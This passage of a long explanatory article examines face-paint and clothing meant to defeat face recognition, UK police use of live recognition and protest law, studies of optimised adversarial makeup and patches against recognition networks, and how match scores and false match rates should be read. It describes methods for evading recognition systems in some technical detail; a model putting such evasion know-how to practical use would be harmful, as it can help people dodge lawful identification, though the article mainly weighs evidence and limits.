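Weckert had started with a random pattern and changed its colours and parts step by step to lower YOLO's confidence that the image showed a person. He designed the shirt in response to police cameras that detect people and objects at Kotbusser Tor, a busy Berlin underground station. He worries that such systems will send police to homeless people because they are lying on the ground. But the police won't say which software the cameras run, so he can't claim that the shirt works there. He plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

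His shirt doesn't target face recognition, and a pattern below the chin leaves the face unchanged. Other clothing also works on some systems and fails on others. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked past a home security camera in clothes from two makers, and the camera never alerted her to a person. But the clothes didn't fool a program that recognised body poses. A pair of glasses that block or reflect infrared light defeated her iPhone's face recognition, but the security camera still detected a person.

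In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the idea cool but fears that such clothing is "mostly security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He points out that even a tested design may stop working when the software changes. The same worry applies to makeup, perhaps more strongly, because each wearer paints the pattern anew. A protester who believes that paint has made her anonymous may go somewhere, or stand next to someone, she would otherwise have avoided.

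### The growth of police face recognition

The Met had been trying out live face recognition since 2016, and announced in January 2020 that it would start using it in regular operations. The Dazzle Club received a large number of inquiries over the next few days. The technology's accuracy was easy to criticize at the time. Pete Fussey, a surveillance researcher at the University of Essex, had watched six of the trials for a review that the police commissioned. The system raised 42 alerts, and he could verify that it had the right person in only eight of them, or 19%.

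Police use of live face recognition has grown since then. *England* (2026), a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists 14 forces in England and Wales that had used it by June 2026. The government had promised to fund 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50. Police in Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one for every 19,000 scans.

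The Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London, for six months and made more than 170 arrests, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The force reported only one false alert from almost half a million scans, although Statewatch points out that it hadn't released its full evaluation. If the figure is right, protests that focus on the technology's mistakes will persuade fewer people than they did in 2020, though objections to constant identification don't depend on the error rate.

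On 16 May 2026, the Met used live face recognition in a protest operation for the first time. The protest was "Unite the Kingdom", a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson that drew about 60,000 people. Officers put the cameras at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras stations, where many marchers were likely to arrive, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026). The Dazzle Club had held its August 2019 walk in the same district.

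The cameras led to three arrests, all of people wanted for failing to appear in court. According to Vibe 107.6's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*, the police said that none of the three had any link to that march or to a pro-Palestinian march on the same day. A camera outside a station scans people on their way to a protest, so a marcher who puts on paint only after the crowd has gathered may already have passed it.

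In August, Transport for London began a trial at Underground stations, and the Met plans to put cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The force has also won a court case over whether its policy complies with human rights law.

British police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage for faces afterwards. They can keep some of the resulting data until a person's 100th birthday, with a review every ten years, according to Statewatch's *UK police footage of protests can be held for decades*. To keep protecting a protester, face paint that fools today's software would also have to fool software written later.

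### Why not just wear a mask?

Harvey told Dazed in 2025 that blocking face recognition with a mask or bandana was "somewhat trivial", and that the hard part was balancing legal and aesthetic constraints. He may be a little too confident about masks, since Facebook's detector found most of the faces with scarves in Wilber and colleagues' tests. But covering the mouth and nose hides a large part of the face, and a mask is much easier to put on and take off than paint.

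The law on hiding one's identity at protests has become stricter in England and Wales. Under a 1994 law, police in a designated area could already make people remove an item if officers reasonably believed they were wearing it to hide their identity. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order offences factsheet* explains that a protester could obey, walk to another area and put the mask back on. Since 29 June 2026, concealing one's identity at a protest in a designated area has itself been an offence (Byline Times, 2026). The penalty is up to a month in prison, a fine of up to £1,000, or both.

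Police can designate an area if they reasonably believe that a protest there has involved or is likely to involve offences, and that designating the area would help prevent or limit them. They must also take reasonable steps to tell the public, as the rights group Liberty explains. Whetton (2025) analysed the offence in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* while Parliament was still considering it. In that version, a designation lasted up to 24 hours and could be extended by another 24, and people who covered their faces for health, religious or work reasons had a defence.

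It isn't clear whether this offence covers face paint. Amnesty International UK read an earlier version of the bill as covering concealment by a face covering "or any other means", which would include paint. But an amendment that campaigners supported in Big Brother Watch's *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2026) uses the words "wearing or otherwise using the item", which fit a scarf better than makeup. A defendant could also argue that dazzle makeup doesn't conceal her identity, because her friends can still recognise her. The prosecution might reply that she wore it so that a police system couldn't. Paint may be legally safer than a mask, but protesters can't rely on that until a court decides.

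### Attention and learning

The Dazzle Club's events drew coverage from AP, The World and Coda Story, though only about 20 people might take part in a walk. Reactions on the street varied. A woman who joined the Shoreditch walk expected stares and heckling and was surprised that "people ignored us", although The World's reporter saw many commuters and tourists staring. Rowlands wrote that the painted group's arrival at Canary Wharf, a private estate of office towers, set off a flurry of radio calls and that people stopped them several times.

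It is much harder to show that this attention changed anything. The King's Cross developer dropped its cameras, but the public outcry had begun before the club existed. Police use of face recognition kept growing.

Hart's main evidence that the walks taught people something is what walkers told her afterwards. The most common comment was that they hadn't realised there were so many cameras, even though nobody from the club had pointed any out. This is one founder's recollection of remarks by people who had chosen to come, and the remarks were about cameras in general rather than face recognition. Still, it's plausible that walking in silence for an hour with a painted face makes people notice cameras more.

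People who paint their faces until a phone stops detecting them also learn that the software can miss a face that is obvious to everyone in the room. But they may conclude too much from this. Roderick told Coda Story that the systems were "still quite stupid", and the article credited CV Dazzle with duping face recognition cameras, although the group had tried it only on phone software. Sledui's admission that its first designs had failed was probably a better lesson.

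### Resistance or personal style?

Torin Monahan, a surveillance scholar at the University of North Carolina, published the best-known criticism in his 2015 article "The Right to Hide?". He summarised it for a wider audience in the National Communication Association's *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015). In his view, projects such as CV Dazzle treat surveillance as inevitable and leave it to each person to adapt. Harvey had compared his camouflage to deception by animals, and Monahan took this to imply that people who fail to adapt may deserve to become prey.

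Monahan's other main objection is that surveillance doesn't affect everyone equally. Police watch some groups much more closely than others, and pictures of "privileged white bodies" in face paint can distract from this. He would prefer projects that expose what institutions do and help people act together.

In *Now You See It*, a 2021 essay in Real Life, the researcher Os Keyes argues that a face recognition system includes the people who watch the screens and the officers who make the stops, and that paint that hides a face from the algorithm makes the wearer stand out to them. A white wearer might pass for someone on the way to a concert, but Keyes argues that the paint increases the danger for people whom the police already treat with suspicion. Keyes recommends collective action, and a mask for anyone who needs to hide at a street protest.

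The artists accept some of this. Hart said of the walks that "we made ourselves so visible in order to hide", in an interview that the Taipei Times republished. Roderick wanted designs that were less outrageous and more commonplace. She called the contest with the software an arms race in which no single design would last a lifetime. Harvey described dazzle as a technique rather than a fixed pattern, and later told Dazed that he expected fashion to contribute more to the solution than technology would.

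These replies address designs going out of date but not unequal risk. The club hadn't ignored discrimination, since Roderick cited the higher error rates for black people as one reason for her anger about King's Cross, but that awareness doesn't make the paint any safer for a black protester.

The complaint about individualism applies much better to a tutorial watched alone than to the Dazzle Club, whose members painted one another and walked together in response to particular cameras. Hart called this "sociable resistance". The walks didn't compete with legal campaigning, since Big Brother Watch was challenging the Met's use of face recognition in court during the same period. Keyes accepts Harvey's project as art meant to provoke, and mainly objects to media coverage that presents the makeup as practical protection.

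The legal scholar Scott Skinner-Thompson argues in *Performative Privacy* that many attempts to keep one's privacy in public themselves express resistance to surveillance. On this view, a painted face can communicate an objection even if the camera still recognises the wearer, and a law against concealment may also restrict what a protester can express.

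## Can makeup designed by an algorithm defeat current face recognition?

Makeup designed by an algorithm can defeat some current recognition networks, but others still recognise nearly everyone who wears it, at least in clear photographs. The two main experiments with real makeup on real faces had very different results. In one, a network recognised the wearers in only 1.22% of video frames. In the other, ten networks made the right match in about 80% of comparisons on average. These designs are meant to change the face's embedding, whereas the early CV Dazzle looks were meant to stop the software from finding the face at all.

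### Designing on a substitute

People who want to avoid recognition can rarely examine the network that an airport or a police force uses. The designer therefore works on a substitute, usually a network that anyone can download, and looks for the makeup $m$ that minimises the match score

$$\cos\big(f(x_m),\, f(y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the substitute network, $x_m$ is a picture of the person wearing the makeup, and $y$ is a picture of the same person's bare face. The formula doesn't include the network behind the real camera, so the design has to transfer to that network.

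Makeup designed against a substitute network may transfer only partly to the real one. Suppose two pictures of a woman's bare face have embeddings 40 degrees apart in both networks, which gives a match score of 0.77. The makeup increases the angle to 75 degrees on the substitute, for a score of 0.26, but only to 65 degrees on the real network, for a score of 0.42. At a threshold of 0.35, the design defeats only the substitute, although it lowers both scores a lot.

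### From the screen to the skin

During the search, the makeup exists only on a screen. Wang and colleagues point out that a physical design loses information twice, once when someone transfers it from the screen to the real world and again when a camera turns it back into pixels.

The first loss is larger for paint than for a printed sticker, because a printer reproduces small details better than a brush does. If a face fills a crop 112 pixels wide, each pixel covers more than a millimetre of skin, and a design that depends on single pixels would need brushwork that precise. The second loss depends on the camera and the scene. When the wearer turns her head, the pattern on one cheek gets narrower and may disappear. A warm lamp shifts all the colours, a shadow adds contrast that the designer didn't plan, and distance blurs the image.

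One remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to simulate many such changes during the search and minimise the average score:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(t_i(x_m)),\, f(y)\big)$$

Each $t_i$ is one simulated change, such as a rotation or a dimmer light. A design that works from only one angle gets a poor average, so the search rejects it. But in any single view, the chosen design can at best match one made for that view alone. A simpler remedy is to allow only coarse designs, which a slightly crooked line won't spoil.

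### Everyday makeup in a corridor

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, wanted makeup that an airport guard wouldn't notice. They designed it using FaceNet, an older and widely used recognition network, as a substitute for the network they wanted to defeat, which had 100 layers and was trained with the ArcFace method.

The researchers designed the makeup separately for each person. A program compared a photograph of the person with other photographs of the same person and with a stranger's, and calculated which parts of the face mattered most for the identification. The researchers added makeup to those parts with a virtual makeup app, tested the new picture on FaceNet, and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. They chose the style of the makeup themselves, allowing only ordinary techniques, such as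 eyeshadow, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows, in everyday colours.

When the algorithm's designs were added to photos digitally, neither network recognised any of the 20 participants. The researchers also made comparison pictures with random makeup that was slightly more intense on average, and the ArcFace network recognised the participants in all of them.

A makeup artist then copied the designs onto the participants, ten women and ten men aged 20 to 28. Each walked along a corridor three times, past two cameras with different angles and lighting. The table shows how often the system recognised the participant, as a share of the frames in which it found a face.

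| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Designed makeup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The comparison between random and designed makeup is the most convincing evidence. Both were applied in an everyday style and tested on the same people in the same corridor. Random makeup reduced recognitions by less than a third, while designed makeup eliminated nearly all of them.

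The low baseline is a reason for caution, because the system failed to recognise bare faces in more than half of the frames and recognised one woman's bare face in only 20.69%. The participants were walking, the cameras compressed the video, and the detector accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, so many of the faces were probably small and blurred. Many bare-face scores must have been close to the threshold, where a small drop prevents a match.

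### Frames are not people

A figure of 1.22% of frames doesn't mean that the system would catch 1.22% of people, because a camera gets many chances at each passer-by. If someone appears in 100 frames, and each has an independent 1.22% chance of a match, the chance of at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0122)^{100} \approx 0.71$$

Real frames aren't independent, and a design may suit one face better than another, so recognised frames tend to cluster. Guetta and colleagues list the results for each participant. Of the 20 participants, 12 were never recognised in their designed makeup and 8 (40%) were recognised at least once, which is well below 71% but far above 1.22%.

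To avoid false alarms, the system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. The man it recognised most often in designed makeup was recognised in 5.22% of frames, or about six, so nobody in designed makeup set off an alert. If one frame had been enough, eight of the 20 people would have set one off. A passer-by can't know which threshold an operator uses.

### Makeup that produces another name

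Two other studies from 2021 tried to make the software give a wrong name. In *Real-World Adversarial Examples Involving Makeup Application*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) carried out a white-box attack on a plain classifier with one class for each of eight colleagues. They trained an image generator to add full-face makeup that raised another colleague's logit above the attacker's, and rewarded it for widening this gap up to 5. They blurred each picture slightly before it reached the classifier to imitate the errors of a person copying the makeup by hand.

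In the untargeted version, where any wrong name would do, the classifier assigned no frames of the video to the attacker and 34% of them to one colleague. Some of the designs meant to make it identify the attacker as a chosen colleague failed once someone had painted them on. The experiment shows that an optimised pattern can still work when applied by hand as makeup, but the task was easy because the classifier had to assign every frame to one of eight people and the designers had access to its internals.

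Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, generated eye shadow for impersonation and focused more on transfer. They trained the generator on three recognition networks and tested it on a fourth. During training, they adjusted the generator to fool two of the three networks and checked whether the adjustment also helped against the third. This favours features that several networks share.

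On ordinary web photographs, the eye shadow produced a match with the chosen target in 6% to 22% of attempts, depending on which network was held back. On high-quality portraits, the range was 23% to 64%. The match thresholds were lenient, each set so that 1% of comparisons between different people would match without any attack.

In the physical test, 20 people tried to pass as 20 others on two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. Yin and colleagues report more success with the makeup than with adversarial glasses or a sticker on a hat. But the participants wore the eye shadow as a printed temporary tattoo, so the test doesn't show whether someone could paint it on with a brush.

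### Stripes and chevrons

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a single makeup pattern that would work on any face, because a personal design requires repeating the whole search for each wearer. People also had to be able to paint it themselves, but it did not have to look natural. The researchers considered only stripes and chevrons, which are rows of V shapes. A few numbers describe such a pattern by giving its colours, angle and band width. Each band had to be at least a sixteenth of the picture wide, since people are unlikely to want to paint dozens of fine lines on a face.

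The search started with a random pattern. A program blended it into photographs of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of pictures from the web. The pattern had 40% opacity and covered only the chosen regions of the face. The program computed the match scores, then changed the pattern's colours, angle and width slightly in the direction that lowered them, for up to 500 rounds. The researchers ran the search ten times on each of four networks, because a single search can get stuck on a mediocre pattern.

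They then tested the patterns on networks that hadn't been used to design them. Accuracy here is the share of same-person photo pairs that a network correctly matches, so a lower number means a more successful attack. The best chevrons designed on TransFace, a transformer, cut its accuracy to 0.466. Chevrons designed on FaceNet cut TransFace's accuracy further, to 0.364, probably because the search on TransFace missed the best patterns.

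Random patterns barely affected most of the networks. TransFace's accuracy averaged 0.999 across 100 random patterns blended into photographs. FaceNet was less accurate, with an average of 0.844 for one version and a low of 0.270 for the most effective pattern, so a random pattern can work well against an old network.

### Painting with an image generator

A flat overlay doesn't follow the curves of a face, so for a more realistic test, Borsukiewicz and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Because an image generator might change a person's features, they also had it redraw the photographs without any pattern. The networks still matched at least 98% of those pairs, so the redrawing itself did little to impair recognition.

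The best pattern, a set of chevrons, reduced the average accuracy of the ten networks to 0.262. Two random patterns left it at 0.880 and 0.856. If real paint had worked equally well, the chevrons would have made roughly three out of four comparisons fail.

### Twenty painted volunteers

For the test on people, three painters applied patterns to 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to apply and about as long to wash off. The researchers photographed each volunteer with a bare face, a random pattern, the best chevrons and the best stripes from a limited range of colours. They used five poses and two distances, and took extra pictures of people who normally wear glasses, for a total of 1,120 photographs.

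The table gives the accuracy of each network, from the most to the least affected. SFace and IDiff-Face are networks trained on computer-generated faces.

| Network | Bare face | Random pattern, painted | Best chevrons, painted | Best chevrons, generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA | 0.986 | 0.900 | 0.553 | 0.035 |
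| SFace | 0.989 | 0.902 | 0.680 | 0.041 |
| IDiff-Face | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.365 |
| IResNet50 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.801 | 0.310 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.907 | 0.497 |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.487 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.442 |
| IResNet100 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.117 |
| IResNet18 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.168 |
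| Average | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.262 |

Paint of any kind had some effect, as Ibsen and colleagues had also found for festival paint and tattoos that covered much of the face. The algorithm made a real difference, since the optimised chevrons lowered average accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the random pattern.

The networks varied widely around the average of 0.802. The chevrons defeated one version of FaceNet in just over half of the comparisons. Five of the ten networks stayed above 0.90 and averaged 0.943, so the paint prevented a match in only about one in 18 of their comparisons.

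The transformers resisted well, but resistance didn't consistently increase with size among the three IResNets. IResNet18, the smallest, resisted best of all, and IResNet50 did much worse than both IResNet18 and the largest IResNet. Borsukiewicz and colleagues nevertheless attribute the resistance to transformers and larger IResNet models.

The stripes in limited colours were nearly as effective as the chevrons, with an average accuracy of 0.828. This matters for anyone who can't wear arbitrary colours. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the researchers mention military uses, where camouflage must also be inconspicuous to people.

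### Why did the generated faces exaggerate the effect?

The same chevrons reduced average accuracy to 0.262 in generated images but only to 0.802 on painted people. Part of the difference presumably comes from the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues had tested the effect of small errors by making ten slightly altered versions of each optimised pattern, and for most networks the accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But they changed the colours by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, and a different lamp can easily change a colour by more than that.

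The volunteers' photographs also differed from pictures found on the web. They were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all the pictures of each person on the same day. Web pictures of one person may be years apart, with different lighting and expressions. The volunteers' match scores therefore started far above the threshold. The paint lowered the typical score considerably, but often not below the threshold.

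The experiment changed the people and the photographs as well as the paint, so the drop from 0.995 to 0.802 and the drop to 0.262 do not cleanly measure how much a design loses when it moves from a digital image to a real face. The researchers could have separated these effects by having the image generator paint the same patterns onto the volunteers' own bare-faced photographs.

The tested patterns ranked in the same order on real faces as on the generated images, with the chevrons ahead of the stripes and both far ahead of the random pattern. The generated images were less reliable for predicting how the networks would rank. IResNet100 had the third-lowest accuracy on the generated images, at 0.117, but the second-highest on painted faces, at 0.950.

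### Can both experiments be right?

Guetta and colleagues nearly eliminated recognition by a 100-layer ArcFace network, but IResNet100, a closely related network, still matched 95% of the pairs in the later experiment. A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much of this difference could come from the starting point. Suppose a person's match scores follow a bell curve across pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and makeup lowers every score by 0.2.

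| Setting | Average bare-face score | Recognised without makeup | Recognised with makeup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor video | At the threshold | 50% | 2.3% |
| Posed photographs | 0.3 above the threshold | 99.9% | 84% |

The same makeup looks almost perfect in the corridor and mediocre in the posed photographs. The measured results have a similar pattern, so the makeup in the two experiments may have differed less in strength than the headline numbers suggest.

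Guetta and colleagues may also have had better makeup. They designed it for each person's face and had a professional apply it, whereas Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted the same pattern on everyone. Nobody has compared the two kinds of design on the same people with the same cameras.

The corridor result is probably more relevant to a protester, because street cameras rarely get a well-lit portrait. But if the police get one clear picture from a press photographer, the result from the posed photographs is a better guide.

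### Skilled artists without an algorithm

Some makeup artists can fool recognition software without any optimisation, though an early test suggested that this was rare. In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) took pictures from online video tutorials in which people made themselves up to look like someone else. They ran 428 impersonation attempts on a commercial system, and 6.3% succeeded when the system was set to match one in a thousand comparisons between different people (a false match rate of 0.1%).

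A year later, Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues from the same research group looked for better artists. For *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, they collected high-quality pictures of artists who use makeup to look like celebrities. They compared each made-up face with the celebrity's to test impersonation, and with the artist's bare face to test concealment. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

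| False match rate | Concealment, ArcFace | Concealment, commercial | Impersonation, ArcFace | Impersonation, commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 41.0% | 70.9% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.1% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| 0.001% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 9.8% | 20.4% |

Stricter settings make impersonation harder and concealment easier because they require a higher score for a match. At the 0.1% setting, both kinds of attack succeeded about seven times in ten, while ordinary beauty makeup prevented a match in only about one in a hundred comparisons.

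The artists didn't need to resemble their targets. Before the makeup, their match scores with the celebrities were no higher than those between random strangers, and some successful pairs differed in sex or had a large age gap. Drozdowski and colleagues conclude that an artist's skill with makeup matters much more than the artist's own face.

These numbers describe skilled artists' best work. The 54 impersonation pictures came from only seven people, who presumably posted only their successes. Some had also changed their hair, and the researchers left out awkward angles and extreme expressions. Even so, nearly all the concealment figures are higher than those the chevrons achieved on any of the ten networks. The exception is the 41.0% against ArcFace at the most lenient setting, which the chevrons exceeded on both versions of FaceNet. Making up the whole face to look like someone else's seems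 to change the embedding more than painting a geometric pattern over it, although the two experiments used different photographs and thresholds.

### Can a system notice the makeup?

A system can reject masks and printed photographs whenever it detects them, since honest users have no reason to wear a printed photograph. But a border gate that refused everyone wearing makeup would turn away a large share of honest travellers.

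Rathgeb and colleagues therefore looked for signs of impersonation rather than for makeup as such. Their detector subtracts the embedding of the stored picture from the embedding of the face at the camera, number by number. They trained a second program to recognise which differences are typical of an attack. There weren't enough real attacks to train it, so they made 3,290 artificial ones by warping a stranger's face towards the target's shape and digitally adding the target's makeup.

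The detector's equal error rate was 0.7% with ArcFace embeddings and 3.3% with FaceNet embeddings. This is the share of mistakes when the detector is set to miss attacks as often as it raises false alarms. When it could examine only the face at the camera, the rate rose to 38.8%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The detector's accuracy therefore came almost entirely from comparing that face with the stored picture.

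That design suits a passport gate, where travellers claim an identity and the system has a picture to check. It is little use against people dodging recognition on a street, because they claim no identity and the system has no way to select which stored picture to subtract. The researchers tested the design on the older and weaker attacks, so the low error rate may not hold for the most skilled artists.

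*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a detector that needs no stored picture. It targets realistic disguises, which may include latex or silicone pieces as well as cosmetics. One network processes the whole face and estimates which of seven regions, such as the forehead or the nose, are most informative. Separate networks then analyze each region, because a disguise may change the nose but not the cheeks. The final decision gives more weight to the informative regions.

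The detector had an equal error rate of 9.76% on 853 pictures of disguised people and 719 of undisguised people, collected from the web and existing datasets. At the corresponding threshold, it would wrongly flag about one in ten undisguised people, which is far too many for a busy airport. It did much better on an older collection of attacks, with no errors on makeup for impersonation or concealment. Taraghi and colleagues left out fantasy makeup, so the results don't show how the detector would respond to chevrons, though a guard would notice those without it.

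### What have newer tests added?

Much of the recent research on "adversarial makeup" edits photographs instead of using real cosmetics. *Adv-Makeup* and its successors use image generators, and the review in *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes a series of methods that add increasingly natural makeup to photographs. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) lets users describe the makeup they want in words. Such tools may protect a picture that someone edits before posting it online, but they can't protect a person from being recognized through someone else's camera.

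The closest recent physical test used a printed patch on the forehead. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues built a grey, symmetrical pattern from soft blobs. At each step, they tried a batch of random blobs and kept the one that lowered the match score most. They needed only the scores from an ArcFace network, not access to its inner workings, and used between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

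Ten people then wore the patch while walking towards a camera. The ArcFace network misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the comparison database. FaceNet, which wasn't used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. There is no figure for the same people without the patch, so the video itself may have caused some of the errors. But covering the forehead can't explain the results on digital pictures, where a plain grey rectangle in the same place defeated ArcFace only 2.3% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the pattern.

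Trimming the top of the patch made little difference, but removing its lower edge, just above the eyebrows, nearly eliminated the effect. The area around the eyes was also decisive for the old Viola-Jones detector, which worked in a completely different way.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) places a reflection between the face and the camera, also without touching the face. It uses Pepper's ghost, a Victorian stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects an image into the audience's view. The paper reports a high success rate against five open-source recognition networks, and the reflection also got past programs that check for fake faces. The method requires equipment in front of the camera, so it is better suited to fooling an unattended gate than to hiding someone walking down a street.

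### What about commercial systems?

The evidence on commercial systems is thin. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually photograph the wearer in a laboratory and upload the pictures to a service such as Face++ or Tencent's, or they try to unlock a phone. Neither test reproduces a camera network that checks faces against a police watchlist.

Yin and colleagues tested commercial services, but with printed tattoos. Drozdowski and colleagues tested an unnamed commercial product with pictures of skilled artists whose makeup was not designed by an algorithm. Guetta and colleagues tested only an open network, and Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that their patch may not work on proprietary systems.

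The only result for the painted chevrons and stripes on a commercial system is anecdotal. Several of the 20 volunteers told Borsukiewicz and colleagues that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID, Apple's face recognition, while wearing a pattern. The researchers don't report how many people tried. They suspect that Apple's threshold for a match is very strict. If so, the failures are weak evidence that the patterns would defeat a police search.

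If a police system resembles the five most resistant networks in the 2026 experiment, the chevrons would fail to defeat it in about 94 of 100 comparisons between clear pictures taken on the same day. They might work much better against distant video or an old mugshot, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested neither.

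## What does a face match score mean?

A face match score measures the similarity of two pictures, not the probability that they show the same person, even if the software displays it as a percentage. To estimate that probability, a user also needs to know how often pictures of different people score as high, how long the watchlist is, and how many of the people on it are likely to pass the camera.

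### Scores have no common scale

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation on NIST's tests of the technology, gives the scores four programs computed for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

| Program | Score | Share of different-person pairs that score at least as high | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
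| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | Less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Thales Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48% | Failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |

A score of 0.4118 was a strong match in one program, while 0.562 was a failure in another. The third column puts the scores on a common scale by giving the false match rate a system would have if its operator set the threshold at that score.

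The first row means that less than one in 2 million pairs of photographs of different people score this high. The user wants to know a different rate, the share of high-scoring pairs that show different people. That share can be much higher in a crowd, where nearly every comparison is between different people.

### From a false match rate to a probability

A live camera system compares each face with every entry on its watchlist, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If the list has $N$ entries and the false match rate is FMR, the chance that an unlisted passer-by matches at least one of them is

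$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

The approximation works when the result is small. In an example from Grother, a casino compares its visitors with 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alerts.

Now suppose 100,000 people pass a camera at a station. The watchlist has 10,000 entries, and the false match rate is one in 100 million. Each unlisted person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching someone on the list, which gives about 10 false alerts. The share of alerts that are correct then depends on how many listed people pass and how many of them the system finds.

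| Listed people who pass | Share found | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 50, wearing makeup | 30% | 15 | 10 | 60% |

The threshold is the same in all three rows, but an officer who stops people because of an alert is wrong about one time in five in the first row and more than two times in three in the second. The makeup in the third row hides 30 more of the listed people. It also makes the remaining alerts less reliable, because it removes correct alerts and leaves the false ones.

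Bayes' rule gives the same results and shows where they come from. The system makes a billion comparisons (100,000 times 10,000), and in the first row only 50 of them pair a listed person with that person's own picture. Before looking at the score, the odds that a given comparison is one of those 50 are about 1 to 20 million. A score above the threshold is 90 million times as likely for the same person as for two strangers (0.9 divided by one in 100 million). Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that the match is correct. The chance is no higher, even though a match is extremely strong evidence, because so few of the comparisons are between two pictures of the same person.

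The starting odds are much better for a phone. If its owner is holding it in 99 out of 100 attempts to unlock it, the odds that the face is the owner's start at 99 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to about 9 billion to 1.

The example treats all alerts alike, although an alert with a score far above the threshold is more likely to be right than one just above it. It also keeps the watchlist fixed. With ten times as many entries and the same 50 listed people passing, there would be 100 false alerts and only 31% of alerts would be right. Operators usually respond to a longer list by raising the threshold, which makes the system miss more people. Grother adds that with some algorithms the rate of false alerts stays roughly constant as the list grows.

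Real systems can do much better than this example, as the single false alert that the Metropolitan Police reported from Croydon suggests.

### The false match rate varies between groups

A single false match rate is an average over many kinds of people. Grother shows results for a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm, with one threshold for everyone and a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. When the algorithm compared different people from the same group, the rate was 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The same score is therefore much weaker evidence that two photos show the same person when the photos are of elderly Nigerian women than when they are of young Polish men.

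In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second. Nobody matches anyone from the other group. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the database, the first group gets 200 false matches and the second gets 8. The first group is a fifth of the database but gets 96% of the false matches.

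NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms for a 2019 report and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than others, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory found that the tool police use to search their national database was in some circumstances more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes police and crime commissioners, who concluded that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

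Picture quality also affects the score, and at a fixed threshold bad pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother warns that very small pictures, such as faces of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between different people, and that the false match rate also rises as the head turns away from the camera. One plausible explanation is that two blurred faces resemble each other in their blur. Such pictures are the nearest thing in ordinary face recognition to fooling images, because the network computes a confident-looking embedding from a picture with hardly any face in it.

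### How often do current programs miss someone?

NIST's tests measure how often face recognition systems miss a match on several kinds of pictures. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which took part in the tests, reports the March 2023 results. The threshold was set so that 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match. The table gives the share of searches that missed a person who was in the database.

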